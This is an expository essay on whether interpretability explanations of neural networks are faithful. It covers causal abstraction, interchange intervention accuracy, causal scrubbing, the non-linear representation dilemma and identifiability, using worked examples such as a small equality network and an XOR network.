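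This condition concerns what activations represent, and Nguyen and Frigg's point concerns what models represent, but both apply whenever an explanation assigns a meaning to an activation. An online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, uses an old example from philosophy to describe the difficulty. Suppose an activation responds to horses and sometimes, by mistake, to a cow at night. If its meaning is whatever it correlates with, then it means "horse, or cow at night", and its response to the cow was not a mistake.

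Correlation scores favour this second reading. Suppose 90 of 1,000 pictures show horses, and a neuron fires equally strongly on all of these and on 10 pictures of cows at night, but on no others. The description "horses" has a correlation of 0.94 with the neuron's firing, while "horses or cows at night" has a correlation of 1. So when a network makes mistakes, a correct description of what its neurons stand for gets a lower score.

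The dialogue's main answer is that an activation's meaning depends on what training optimised it to do. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and an activation's function could likewise be to indicate horses. One of the two speakers doubts this solution, and a reader objects that people can be wrong about things that never mattered to evolution, such as whether a light is a star or a comet. The reader would instead look at the network's later predictions. If it predicts a horse in better light, it has mistaken the cow for a horse.

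Harding's last condition does not distinguish the description "a horse" from "a horse or a cow at night", because a network that mistakes an empty field for the first also mistakes it for the second. The network's training history and later predictions could help decide between the descriptions, but a correlation between a description and a neuron's firing includes neither.

### One ur-explanation in every network?

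Users would have less to stipulate if every network contained exactly one true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that every network does contain one, the ur-explanation. They adapt Putnam's no-miracles argument for believing scientific theories. Theories accurately predict things nobody has yet observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So they are probably close to true, and the things they mention, such as electrons, are probably real.

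Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to networks. Networks also predict new cases very well, so it would be a miracle if their internal representations and computations did not roughly correspond to the world. They conclude that a trained network contains representations and ur-explanations to find. They then apply the reasoning to a researcher's proposed explanation that predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer, where the activations meet Harding's conditions. It would be too great a coincidence if such explanations were routinely wrong, so there is reason to believe that this one roughly matches the ur-explanation.

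They then conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique, but no step of the argument supports uniqueness. A network's success is evidence that it contains some structure that corresponds to the world, but that structure could have several true descriptions. Their definition ties an ur-explanation to a distribution of inputs, and they accept that one can interpret a network only at a chosen precision. There could then be at most one ur-explanation for each choice of distribution and precision, so the ur-explanation cannot determine which distribution and precision to use.

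The second application has a further weakness, because Harding's conditions do not exclude the false rival of the pairwise explanation. The rival, with its variables D1 and D2, also predicts the activations as well as the pairwise explanation does. One can read D1 from H1 and H2, and D2, the final answer, from all four units of the first layer. Setting H1 and H2 to zero makes half of the 16 answers wrong. Copying in the units' activations from another input makes the network get either property wrong. Each variable therefore meets the conditions, even though the rival is wrong about how the variables are connected.

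H1 and H2 affect the answer, which contradicts the rival account, in which nothing uses D1. But the argument only requires the activations to behave like representations under intervention, not that the explanation predict what each intervention will do.

Anyone who argues that a close fit is unlikely to be a coincidence also needs to consider how many false explanations would fit. Suppose that one candidate in 20 is true and always passes the test, and that a quarter of the false ones also pass. For every true candidate that passes, an average of 4.75 false ones pass too, so a candidate that passes has only about a 17% chance of being true. A close fit is even less surprising if someone trained the explanation to fit. Olah's memorising transcoder matched the network on the repeated point because its training rewarded the match. Putnam's argument relies on novel predictions, but the word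 "novel" is missing from the condition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi place on explanations. They suggest that passing Shi and colleagues' statistical tests of circuits could support explanatory faithfulness, but add that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak for that.

A target can have more than one faithful explanation, as long as its true explanations do not contradict one another. The pairwise explanation and the table of weighted sums are both true, and according to both, the answer depends on H1 and H2. The rival explanation is false and contradicts both of them.

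### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

The opposite view is that "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed completing it by requiring that explanations be faithful to the causal chain people take them to describe. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) develops this view in detail.

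An attribution explains a single output by giving every input feature a number for its importance, and a rationale explains it by picking out a set of features that supposedly mattered. Two common scores for rationales come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score for its answer when only the rationale remains, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed. Suppose a model gives the review "wonderful and never boring" a 0.95 probability of being positive and responds to shortened versions as follows.

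| Rationale | Only this word kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | This word deleted | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "never" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

For the review "wonderful and never boring", sufficiency ranks "wonderful" first because that word is enough for a positive verdict, while comprehensiveness ranks "never" first because removing it leaves "wonderful and boring". Neither ranking is wrong, because a rationale is only a set of words, and a reader can take it to mean either that these words are enough for the verdict or that the verdict depends on them.

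Shanklin and colleagues write every such score in one form:

faithfulness = *A* [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν supplies the comparisons, which are altered inputs to the model. The assessment ℓ determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, such as a drop in the score or no change. The aggregation *A* combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Each of these choices can change the result. For example, doubling all the numbers in a perfect attribution leaves their correlation with the model's responses at 1 but raises the average squared error above 0.

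They reconstruct eight published scores in this form and argue that all eight use the same standard, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but rest on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. On this view, no score is correct in general, but each gives a definite result once someone has chosen how to interpret the explanation. Which interpretation is suitable depends on how the explanation will be used.

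The main example is the notice in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. The notice's purpose is a reason to compare the applicant with someone close to the line for approval, but it does not settle how to treat reasons that work together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two reasons 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted reasons alone would lower the log-odds by 4.

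Shanklin and colleagues exclude tests that intervene on the model itself, so their formula does not cover ablation or interchange interventions. The three choices still have close counterparts for circuits.

| Choice | Input attributions and rationales | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Which features to remove and what to put in their place | Which components to ablate, with what values, on which prompts |
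| Assessment | Whether the score should fall, stay the same or change by a predicted amount | Logit difference, squared difference or KL divergence |
| Aggregation | Mean or correlation | Averaging before or after dividing |

Most of the six choices that Miller and colleagues identified for circuits concern the comparisons. Like a rationale, a circuit can be understood as components that are enough to produce the behaviour or as components that the behaviour depends on. Ablating everything else tests the first, and ablating the circuit tests the second. As in the credit notice, joint effects are a problem, because two attention heads that work only in combination can each appear responsible for the whole effect.

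Their conclusion that the scores share one standard of accuracy does not carry over to explanations of internals. They reach it by considering only scores that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. They mention a competing standard, which requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, but treat that kind of dispute as being about what faithfulness is, not how to specify it. For explanations of internals, the dispute is between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. No choice of inputs, assessment or aggregation can resolve it while the score uses only the network's outputs on ordinary inputs, because the pairwise explanation and its false rival always agree on those inputs.

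## Agreement under intervention, and what it shows when any mapping is allowed

The pairwise explanation and its rival differ on what the first pair does inside the equality network, so an intervention there can distinguish them. On the base input (0, 0, 0, 0), setting H1 and H2 to their values on the source (1, 0, 0, 0) changes H1 to 1 and leaves the rest of the first layer at 0. K1 and K3 then become 1 and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer changes from "same" to "different". The pairwise explanation predicts this change, because B1 drops to 0 while B2 stays at 1. The rival predicts that the answer will stay "same", because nothing in it uses D1.

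### Causal abstraction and its score

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. It treats the network *N* and the algorithm *A* as causal models, in which every variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides some of these rules. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ( run(*N*, *i*) ) = run(*A*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here run(*N*, *i*) is the full set of values in the network under the intervention, τ translates those values into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

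In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and the groups do not overlap. Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that one can always reach such an abstraction in three steps. In the equality network, the first step drops K1 to K4, which correspond to no variable. The second merges H1 and H2 into one variable, and H3 and H4 into another. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) in H1 and H2 both count as "unequal".

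This relation either holds or fails, and an explanation of a real network will nearly always fail somewhere. Researchers therefore use a graded score:

interchange intervention accuracy = *E* [ 1 if answer(*N*, *i*) = answer(*A*, ω(*i*)), otherwise 0 ]

where *E* is the average over a chosen set of interchange interventions. If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes inside the network and the score is just the agreement of outputs. The average is also a choice. Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019 to use the largest error over all interventions instead, which would not let many easy cases hide a few failures.

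The equality network has 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, giving 256 combinations. After H1 and H2 take their values from the source, the network's answer depends on the first pair of the source and the second pair of the base. The pairwise explanation predicts this, so it is right on all 256 combinations and scores 1.0. It also scores 1.0 when H3 and H4 take their values from the source instead, or when both groups take theirs at once from two different sources. The rival always predicts the answer to the unmodified base. For each base, this is right only for the 8 sources whose first pair has the same relation as the base's first pair. The rival is therefore right on 128 combinations and scores 0.5, no better than answering "same" every time.

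This is the first metric on which the true explanation of the equality network scores clearly higher than the false one. However, the result depends on which base and source inputs are chosen. If every source happened to have the same relation in its first pair as the base, both explanations would score 1.0.

The ranking also depends on where the variables are placed. K3 is 1 when the first pair is unequal and 0 otherwise, so D1 or B1 could be placed there instead of in H1 and H2. Swapping K3 across the 256 pairs gives a different ranking.

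| Explanation | First pair's variable placed in | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | H1 and H2 | 1.0 |
| Rival | H1 and H2 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise | K3 | 0.625 |
| Rival | K3 | 0.875 |

In K3 the rival scores much higher, because K3 holds the first pair's relation and has little effect on the answer. The score therefore depends on the alignment map as well as the explanation, so a true explanation with a poor map can score lower than a false one with a good map. The natural response is to give each explanation its best map before comparing them.

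### Learning the map

In a trained network, the best map rarely assigns whole units to variables. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example, a network that should output 1 only if both of its binary inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs as coordinates on axes rotated by 20 degrees, and the output unit undoes the rotation and checks whether the inputs sum to 2. On the input (0, 1) the hidden units are about 0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are about 1.28 and 0.60.

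Suppose an explanation places the first input in the first hidden unit. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, it predicts an output of 1. But copying 1.28 into the first unit gives a sum of about 2.20, so the output is 0. Rotating the activations back, swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 2 and an output of 1, as predicted. The explanation therefore describes the correct algorithm and errs only in its choice of coordinates.

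Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and other colleagues developed, finds such coordinates by training. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm will get. The alignment map φ converts the layer's activations into new coordinates, and it must be reversible so that one can convert them back. One training step then goes as follows:

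1. Run the network on a base and a source and convert both sets of activations with φ.
2. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and record its answer *y*.
5. Adjust φ, leaving the network's weights alone, to make the network more likely to answer *y*.

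Training minimises the sum of −log *p*(*y*) over all training examples, where *p*(*y*) is the probability the network gives to the algorithm's answer after the swap. The researcher then reports interchange intervention accuracy on examples kept out of training.

The method originally allowed φ only to rotate or reflect the activations. This was enough for a network that had learned the same-relation task with richer inputs than the equality network's. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of the network's units matched the pairwise algorithm, but a rotation of a hidden layer did.

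The procedure is supposed to test the explanation, but it optimises the map to agree with that explanation. This is harmless as long as a false explanation cannot score highly in the same way.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't train a map and makes only swaps that, according to the explanation, should have no effect. An explanation implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for a particular component. The tester replaces the component's activation with its activation on a random interchangeable input, chosen separately for each component. For components that the explanation calls irrelevant, the tester can use any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform its task as well as before.

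Under the pairwise explanation, H1 and H2 can take their values from any input whose first pair has the same relation, and H3 and H4 from any input whose second pair does. These swaps change none of the 16 answers. Under the rival explanation, which places D1 in H1 and H2, those two units can take their values from any input. On average this makes half of the answers wrong, so scrubbing rejects the rival too.

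Scrubbing misses other errors, and the equality network shows three of them. The first is excess detail. Suppose someone claims that H1 and H2 record the exact values of *x*1 and *x*2. The tester may then swap only between inputs that agree on both values, so no swap changes either unit and the explanation passes. But both units are 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), so they cannot distinguish these inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is also 1.0 here, because it compares only answers. The claim fails the formal definition of causal abstraction, since the same activations would have to translate into two different values.

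The second error concerns what the network does with its variables. In the form described here, scrubbing uses an explanation only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, not to predict the network's output. Suppose an explanation has the correct B1 and B2 but says that the network answers "same" only if both pairs are equal. It permits the same swaps as the pairwise explanation and passes, although it is wrong about the four inputs in which both pairs are unequal. The explanation's interchange intervention accuracy is 0.75.

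The third problem comes from averaging. If the tester compares only the average output before and after the swaps, changes in opposite directions can cancel. Under the rival's swaps, the share of "same" answers is one half both before and after, even though half of the individual answers change on average. Scoring each answer separately solves this problem but not the other two.

### The rock that runs every program

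Philosophers of mind were asking which mappings should be allowed decades before anyone trained an alignment map. An early view of computation was that a physical system runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the program's states occur in the right order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this makes computation trivial. For example, a rock that sits in the sun for four minutes warms up, so it is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we label the first and third states A and the second and fourth B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B and, on this view, has run a program that alternates between those two states. A similar labelling would work for any other program that goes through a sequence of states.

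David Chalmers replied that the view leaves out causation. To run a program, a system must also be able to move to the right next state from states it was never actually in, and nothing about the rock ensures this. He also required more internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components. The physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror the program's rules.

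Interchange interventions test for what Chalmers demanded by checking whether changing one part has the consequences that the algorithm specifies. The rival fails this check. Putnam's trick might seem impossible to repeat against such a test.

### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the trick still works if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They make five assumptions:

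1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle list them. This is true of all texts, and of all images of a fixed size.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would make the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
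5. The network solves the task.

By the theorem, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under these assumptions. For each layer there is a reversible map under which every interchange intervention gives the answer the algorithm predicts, even when the source run itself had swapped values.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer, starting with the activations that can occur at a layer before anyone intervenes there. Because there are only countably many of these and uncountably many real numbers, one can choose new coordinates so that each coordinate has a different value for every activation. The value of any one coordinate then determines the complete state of the layer. Since different inputs never share a state, it also determines the input and the value of every variable in the algorithm, so each variable can be read off its assigned coordinate.

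A swap takes one coordinate from the source and the rest from the base, which gives a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map has to convert this combination back into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, so together they determine the answer that the algorithm would give. The proof converts the combination into activations that make the network give this answer. At least one suitable set of activations exists by the third assumption. Small changes to it do not alter the answer, so there are uncountably many such sets, and each of the countably many combinations can have a different one. The last step extends the map to all remaining activations while keeping it reversible.

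The result holds for every algorithm because the map contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap and, for each one, selects activations that produce this answer. The network only has to turn the selected activations into an output. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that constructing this map requires perfect information about both the activations after each swap and the structure of the network, and they call this a form of extreme overfitting.

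They also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption. Networks with ReLU units can violate it, though the researchers found no collisions in the ones they studied. The third assumption can fail in language models with a very large vocabulary, but other researchers found that nearly all words remain reachable in practice.

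The equality network violates the second assumption, since H1 and H2 are 0 on both (0, 0) and (1, 1). This rules out some false explanations. One is an algorithm that first copies *x*1 into a variable and then computes the answer from this copy and the other three inputs. The first layer often does not retain *x*1. Whenever two swaps involve identical activations but the algorithm predicts different answers for them, at least one of the predictions must be wrong. Counting these conflicts over the 256 pairs shows that no map of the first layer, however complicated, gives this algorithm more than 160 correct predictions, or 0.625. A network that discards information therefore cannot implement every algorithm, but this one keeps all the information that the rival needs.

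### A map that rescues the rival

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the idea with a small example of a translation between the two explanations. B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise.

| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row on the left has a different row on the right, so the translation is reversible. Under this translation, a machine built to the rival's design would count as running the pairwise algorithm. To set B1 to 0 in this machine without changing B2, one would set D1 to 0 and replace the rule for D2 with "1 if *x*3 and *x*4 differ". (The paper describes the change for setting B1 to 1 instead.) It is strange to rewrite a rule rather than only change numbers, but the effect on the output is exactly what the pairwise algorithm predicts.

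The translation also works in the other direction, where it makes the network agree with the rival. The base is again (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0) in the equality network. The rival's proponent now uses the table to read both D1 and D2 from the first layer as a whole. On the base, D1 and D2 are both 1. Swapping in D1 from the source gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. According to the third row, this corresponds to B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, meaning that both pairs are unequal. The map therefore sets H1 and H3 to 1, and the network answers "same", as the rival predicts.

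The same thing happens for all 256 pairs, so the rival's score rises from 0.5 to 1.0. A complete map must also keep apart activations that share the same D1 and D2, but there are more than enough unused values to do so. Under this map, the intervention that the proponent describes as changing D1 alone changes both pairs of units, and the change to the second pair always cancels the effect of the change to the first. The first pair therefore appears to have no influence on the answer.

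Once each explanation may have its best map, interchange intervention accuracy gives the true explanation and the false one the same perfect score.

### What the maps achieved in experiments

A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. With identity maps, they left the units unchanged and searched for the best ones to assign to each variable. Linear maps rotate or reflect the activations, as in the original distributed alignment search. Non-linear maps are reversible neural networks, which become more powerful with more or wider layers.

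The first task was the same-relation task, in which each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. The three candidate algorithms were the pairwise one, one that computed only the left pair's relation first and did the rest in a single step, and one that copied the first object and then computed the answer directly.

For the first two algorithms, the identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. Linear maps alone would therefore suggest that the network represents the relations of the pairs in its early layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested a particular location.

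Even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most powerful map reached over 80% agreement for the pairwise algorithm in the first layer. Guessing between the two answers would give about 50%. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually came to match the most powerful one.

The second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia language models. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". It answered B in the first case and A in the second. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not.

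| Task and network | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Same-relation task, trained, either algorithm based on equality | Falls in the third layer | Close to 100% in every layer |
| Same-relation task, trained, algorithm that copies the first object | About 50% | About 50% |
| Names task, Pythia-410M, fully trained | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Names task, Pythia-410M, random weights | Low, like the model's own accuracy | Close to 100% |

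Models of all four sizes scored 100% with the non-linear map when their weights were random. The two smallest scored lower after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that, late in training, these models' activations point in increasingly similar directions, which makes the information in them harder for the map to extract. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000. One- and two-layer maps became perfect later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own but was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

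A score of 100% on a network with random weights is a clear false positive, because the network has not learned any method for finding the right name. Its activations still differ from prompt to prompt, and a powerful map can use those differences to reach that score.

These results seem to conflict with the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. That assumption is necessary. Without an intervention, the map converts the activations into new coordinates and straight back, so the network gives its ordinary answer. If that answer is wrong, it differs from the algorithm's, whatever map is used. Sutter and colleagues say that an algorithm for a task cannot be an abstraction of a network that fails at the task.

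Interchange intervention accuracy can still reach 100% in such a network, because the step of the proof that deals with swaps does not use the fifth assumption. If the base and the source differ, the swap creates a new combination, and the map can convert it into activations that produce the right answer. So a perfect score on a random network does not show that the network implements the algorithm, because the score can be perfect when the relation it is meant to measure does not hold. Reporting the network's accuracy on unmodified inputs next to the score would expose these cases, but not the rival's perfect score on the equality network, because that network gets every answer right.

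There is also some confusion about whether such maps can be learned. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify the necessary interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, which scored near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the network did retain the first object, so the trained map was probably not powerful enough. For the other two algorithms and the names task, the learned maps scored close to 100%.

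The learned maps also did more than memorise their training examples, since the scores come from held-out examples. But accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that had not occurred in training. The theorem gives no guarantee for new inputs, and the paper leaves open why the learned maps carry over to some and not to others.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Some networks probably store information in non-linear form, which a researcher would miss by allowing only linear maps, but allowing any map makes it possible to confirm nearly any algorithm. Nobody has a principled way to settle the trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy. The same difficulty arose in an earlier debate about probes, because a powerful enough classifier can learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the activations.

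### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it refutes their account. They propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some admissible map, and they are willing to count every map as admissible. On that view, the equality network implements both the pairwise algorithm and its rival.

They defend this by appealing to the purpose of causal explanations. On the interventionist view, which they adopt, a causal explanation describes what would happen if things were different and how to bring about a change. An algorithm with a perfect map does this without error. It specifies which operation on the network corresponds to changing each variable, and the result is always as predicted. The operations are also modular, since each can change one variable without changing the others. Geiger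 and colleagues even find the theorem constructive, because its proof is a recipe for controlling a network in terms that people understand, such as "same shape".

The control is real, but we learn little about the network from it. Under the third assumption, every answer has activations that produce it, so anyone who can set a whole layer freely can obtain any answer. The map in the proof uses this freedom for each swap in turn. Building the map requires working out the algorithm's answer beforehand, which is what the network was supposed to compute.

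Their account also changes what an explanation means. As first stated, the rival explanation is that the network makes no use of the first pair's relation, which is false. With the special map, it means only that the answer stays the same if one changes the first pair's units and makes a compensating change to the second pair's. This is true and compatible with the pairwise explanation. The perfect score supports the second claim, but a reader who sees only the rival's diagram will probably take the score as support for the first.

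Geiger and colleagues address this by separating implementation from explanation. They argue that a true claim that a network implements an algorithm need not explain much. It would be hard to ask for more than this kind of abstraction if we only wanted to understand one network at one moment, on a fully specified set of inputs. But we almost always want to know from a small sample of behaviour what the system will do on other inputs or after further training, and the tasks themselves usually have no exact boundary.

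Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she really compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. The pairwise algorithm supports this prediction only if its variables correspond to something in how she does the task. A map like the one in the proof lists a suitable state for each combination of shapes and faces but has no entry for arrows.

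## Which restrictions on the mapping rule out false explanations

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that researchers who may use any map can confirm nearly any algorithm. Researchers therefore have to forbid some maps, but it is hard to exclude the ones that make false explanations pass without also losing true explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found tens of thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden neurons, even though they used very simple maps that only sort activations into 0s and 1s.

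### Many explanations of one small network

The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of the network using two strategies that researchers also use on larger networks.

The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit first and interprets it afterwards. Researchers listed every possible circuit in a network, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then listed, layer by layer, every logic gate that fitted a neuron's activations. For example, a neuron whose activation is A + B can take the values 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Because many neurons allowed choices like this, the circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all.

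The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its variables. It was tried with two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", and outputs 1 if both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.0, with 159 perfect mappings in total, not counting any mapping contained in a larger one.

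*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a statistical model as identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always produce different distributions of data. Without this property, we cannot use data to tell the hypotheses apart. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. Neither strategy found an identifiable explanation of the XOR network.

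The totals somewhat exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both can be true because a network can compute the same thing twice. A neuron that holds A + B also carries both OR and AND, and it remains an open question which of them the next layer uses. Still, the criteria gave no reason to prefer any one of the 45,543 interpretations.

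As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700, among networks for which the search found any. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. This gives some hope that the numbers are lower in large networks, which learn many tasks. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

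### Linear maps

Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which every new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. Many allow only rotations, which also preserve lengths and right angles. Either restriction rules out the look-up map that made the rival explanation of the equality network appear faithful.

The usual argument for linear maps is that later parts of the network can easily use information in linear form, since each unit first takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks in which linear maps located the variables of an algorithm. These studies used only linear maps from the start, so their results show that linear variables are common but give little evidence about how many nonlinear ones there are.

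At least one kind of network stores information in a form that this restriction excludes. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called onion representations, in which each symbol has its own direction and its position in the sequence determines the size of the activation along that direction. If the first position has size 1 and the third has size 0.01, a symbol that occurs in both has a total size of 1.01. Replacing only the first occurrence means changing that total to 0.01. No linear map can give the two positions separate coordinates, because they share a direction. A network trained on the board game Othello may be another example. One group reported that it represents the board non-linearly, although another group could read the board with linear maps.

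It is less clear whether this happens in large language models. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) say in *Parasite Features* that evidence of non-linear representations is growing, and cite, among other work, studies of how language models handle numbers. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as non-linear. If a model arranges numbers in a circle, no single direction encodes the number, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

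Rotations also admit some false explanations, including the rival explanation of the equality network. Consider a map that replaces the activations of H1 and H2 with their sum and difference, and does the same for H3 and H4. Apart from a constant factor, this map is a rotation. The second layer uses only the two sums, since K1 is (H1 + H2) − (H3 + H4) and the other units are similar. The difference H1 − H2 is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 or −1 if it is unequal, so it holds the rival's variable D1. Swapping this difference never changes the answer, as the rival predicts. The two sums together determine the answer, so they can hold D2. Under this map, the rival's interchange intervention accuracy is 1.0 for both variables.

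As with the look-up map, the score supports a narrower claim than the rival's diagram suggests. The difference has no effect, but the sum H1 + H2 carries the same relation, and the network depends on it.

### Limits on complexity

A complicated map can do the algorithm's work itself, as the map in the 2025 theorem does by looking up the answer to every swap. Limiting the map's layers or parameters should leave more of that work to the network. The same reasoning applies to surrogates, and an experiment with image classifiers shows what can go wrong.

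Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), studied explanations that consist of concepts and importances. A concept is a direction in the activations that supposedly stands for something like a tyre or a headlight, and its importance is a number for how much it matters to a class such as "car". Scoring such an explanation requires a surrogate that turns the concepts back into the network's outputs. One earlier method trained a small network to do this. Another rebuilt the activations from the concepts and passed them to the original network's final layer, without using the importances.

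Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be no more complex than the reasoning a person would do with the explanation. Otherwise an explanation can look simple to its readers while a complicated surrogate that they never see earns the good score. Their own surrogate, SURF, has nothing to train. It calculates the score of class *i* as

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · *c*ᵢₖ

where *c*ᵢₖ is how strongly concept *k* for that class is present in the activation and αᵢₖ is its importance.

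They compared the three surrogates on an explanation they knew to be right, the weights of the network's final layer, and on two versions of it that they had partly or wholly randomised. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of images for which the surrogate and the network predict the same class. The number in brackets is the error in the probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, so 0 is a perfect match.

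| Explanation | Trained surrogate | Rebuilt activations | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% (0.87) | 100% (0.00) | 100% (0.00) |
| Random importances | 9% (0.87) | 100% (0.00) | 97.5% (0.86) |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% (0.13) | 3.3% (0.88) | 1.3% (0.88) |

The trained surrogate, which has about a million parameters, gives random concepts an excellent score. Its flexibility cannot be the whole reason, because it also fails badly on the correct explanation. The second surrogate rejects random concepts but doesn't detect false importances, because it never uses the importances. So a surrogate needs to be simple and to include every part of the explanation. The choice of measure matters too. With random importances, SURF still picks the network's class for 97.5% of images, and only the error in the probabilities reveals the problem.

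The test favours SURF to some extent, because SURF has the same form as the final layer that supplied the correct explanation. When Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven published methods, none did well. One method matched the network's class for 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.63, and the best method had an error of 0.195.

A linear surrogate would wrongly penalize many true explanations of earlier layers, because the computation between those layers and the output is non-linear. Kumar and Ahuja therefore use SURF only on the final layer. For maps in general, how to trade off complexity against accuracy remains an open question, and choosing the simplest explanation does not settle it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this criterion did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether one extra node is a reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Simplicity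 is not enough in the equality network either, where sums and differences of two units are about as simple as a map can be but still make the rival explanation look faithful.

### Success on new inputs

Another possible restriction is to accept a map only if it still works on inputs and versions of the task not used to fit it. A map built for a fixed list of inputs should fail this test, as in Geiger and colleagues' example of the child and the arrows.

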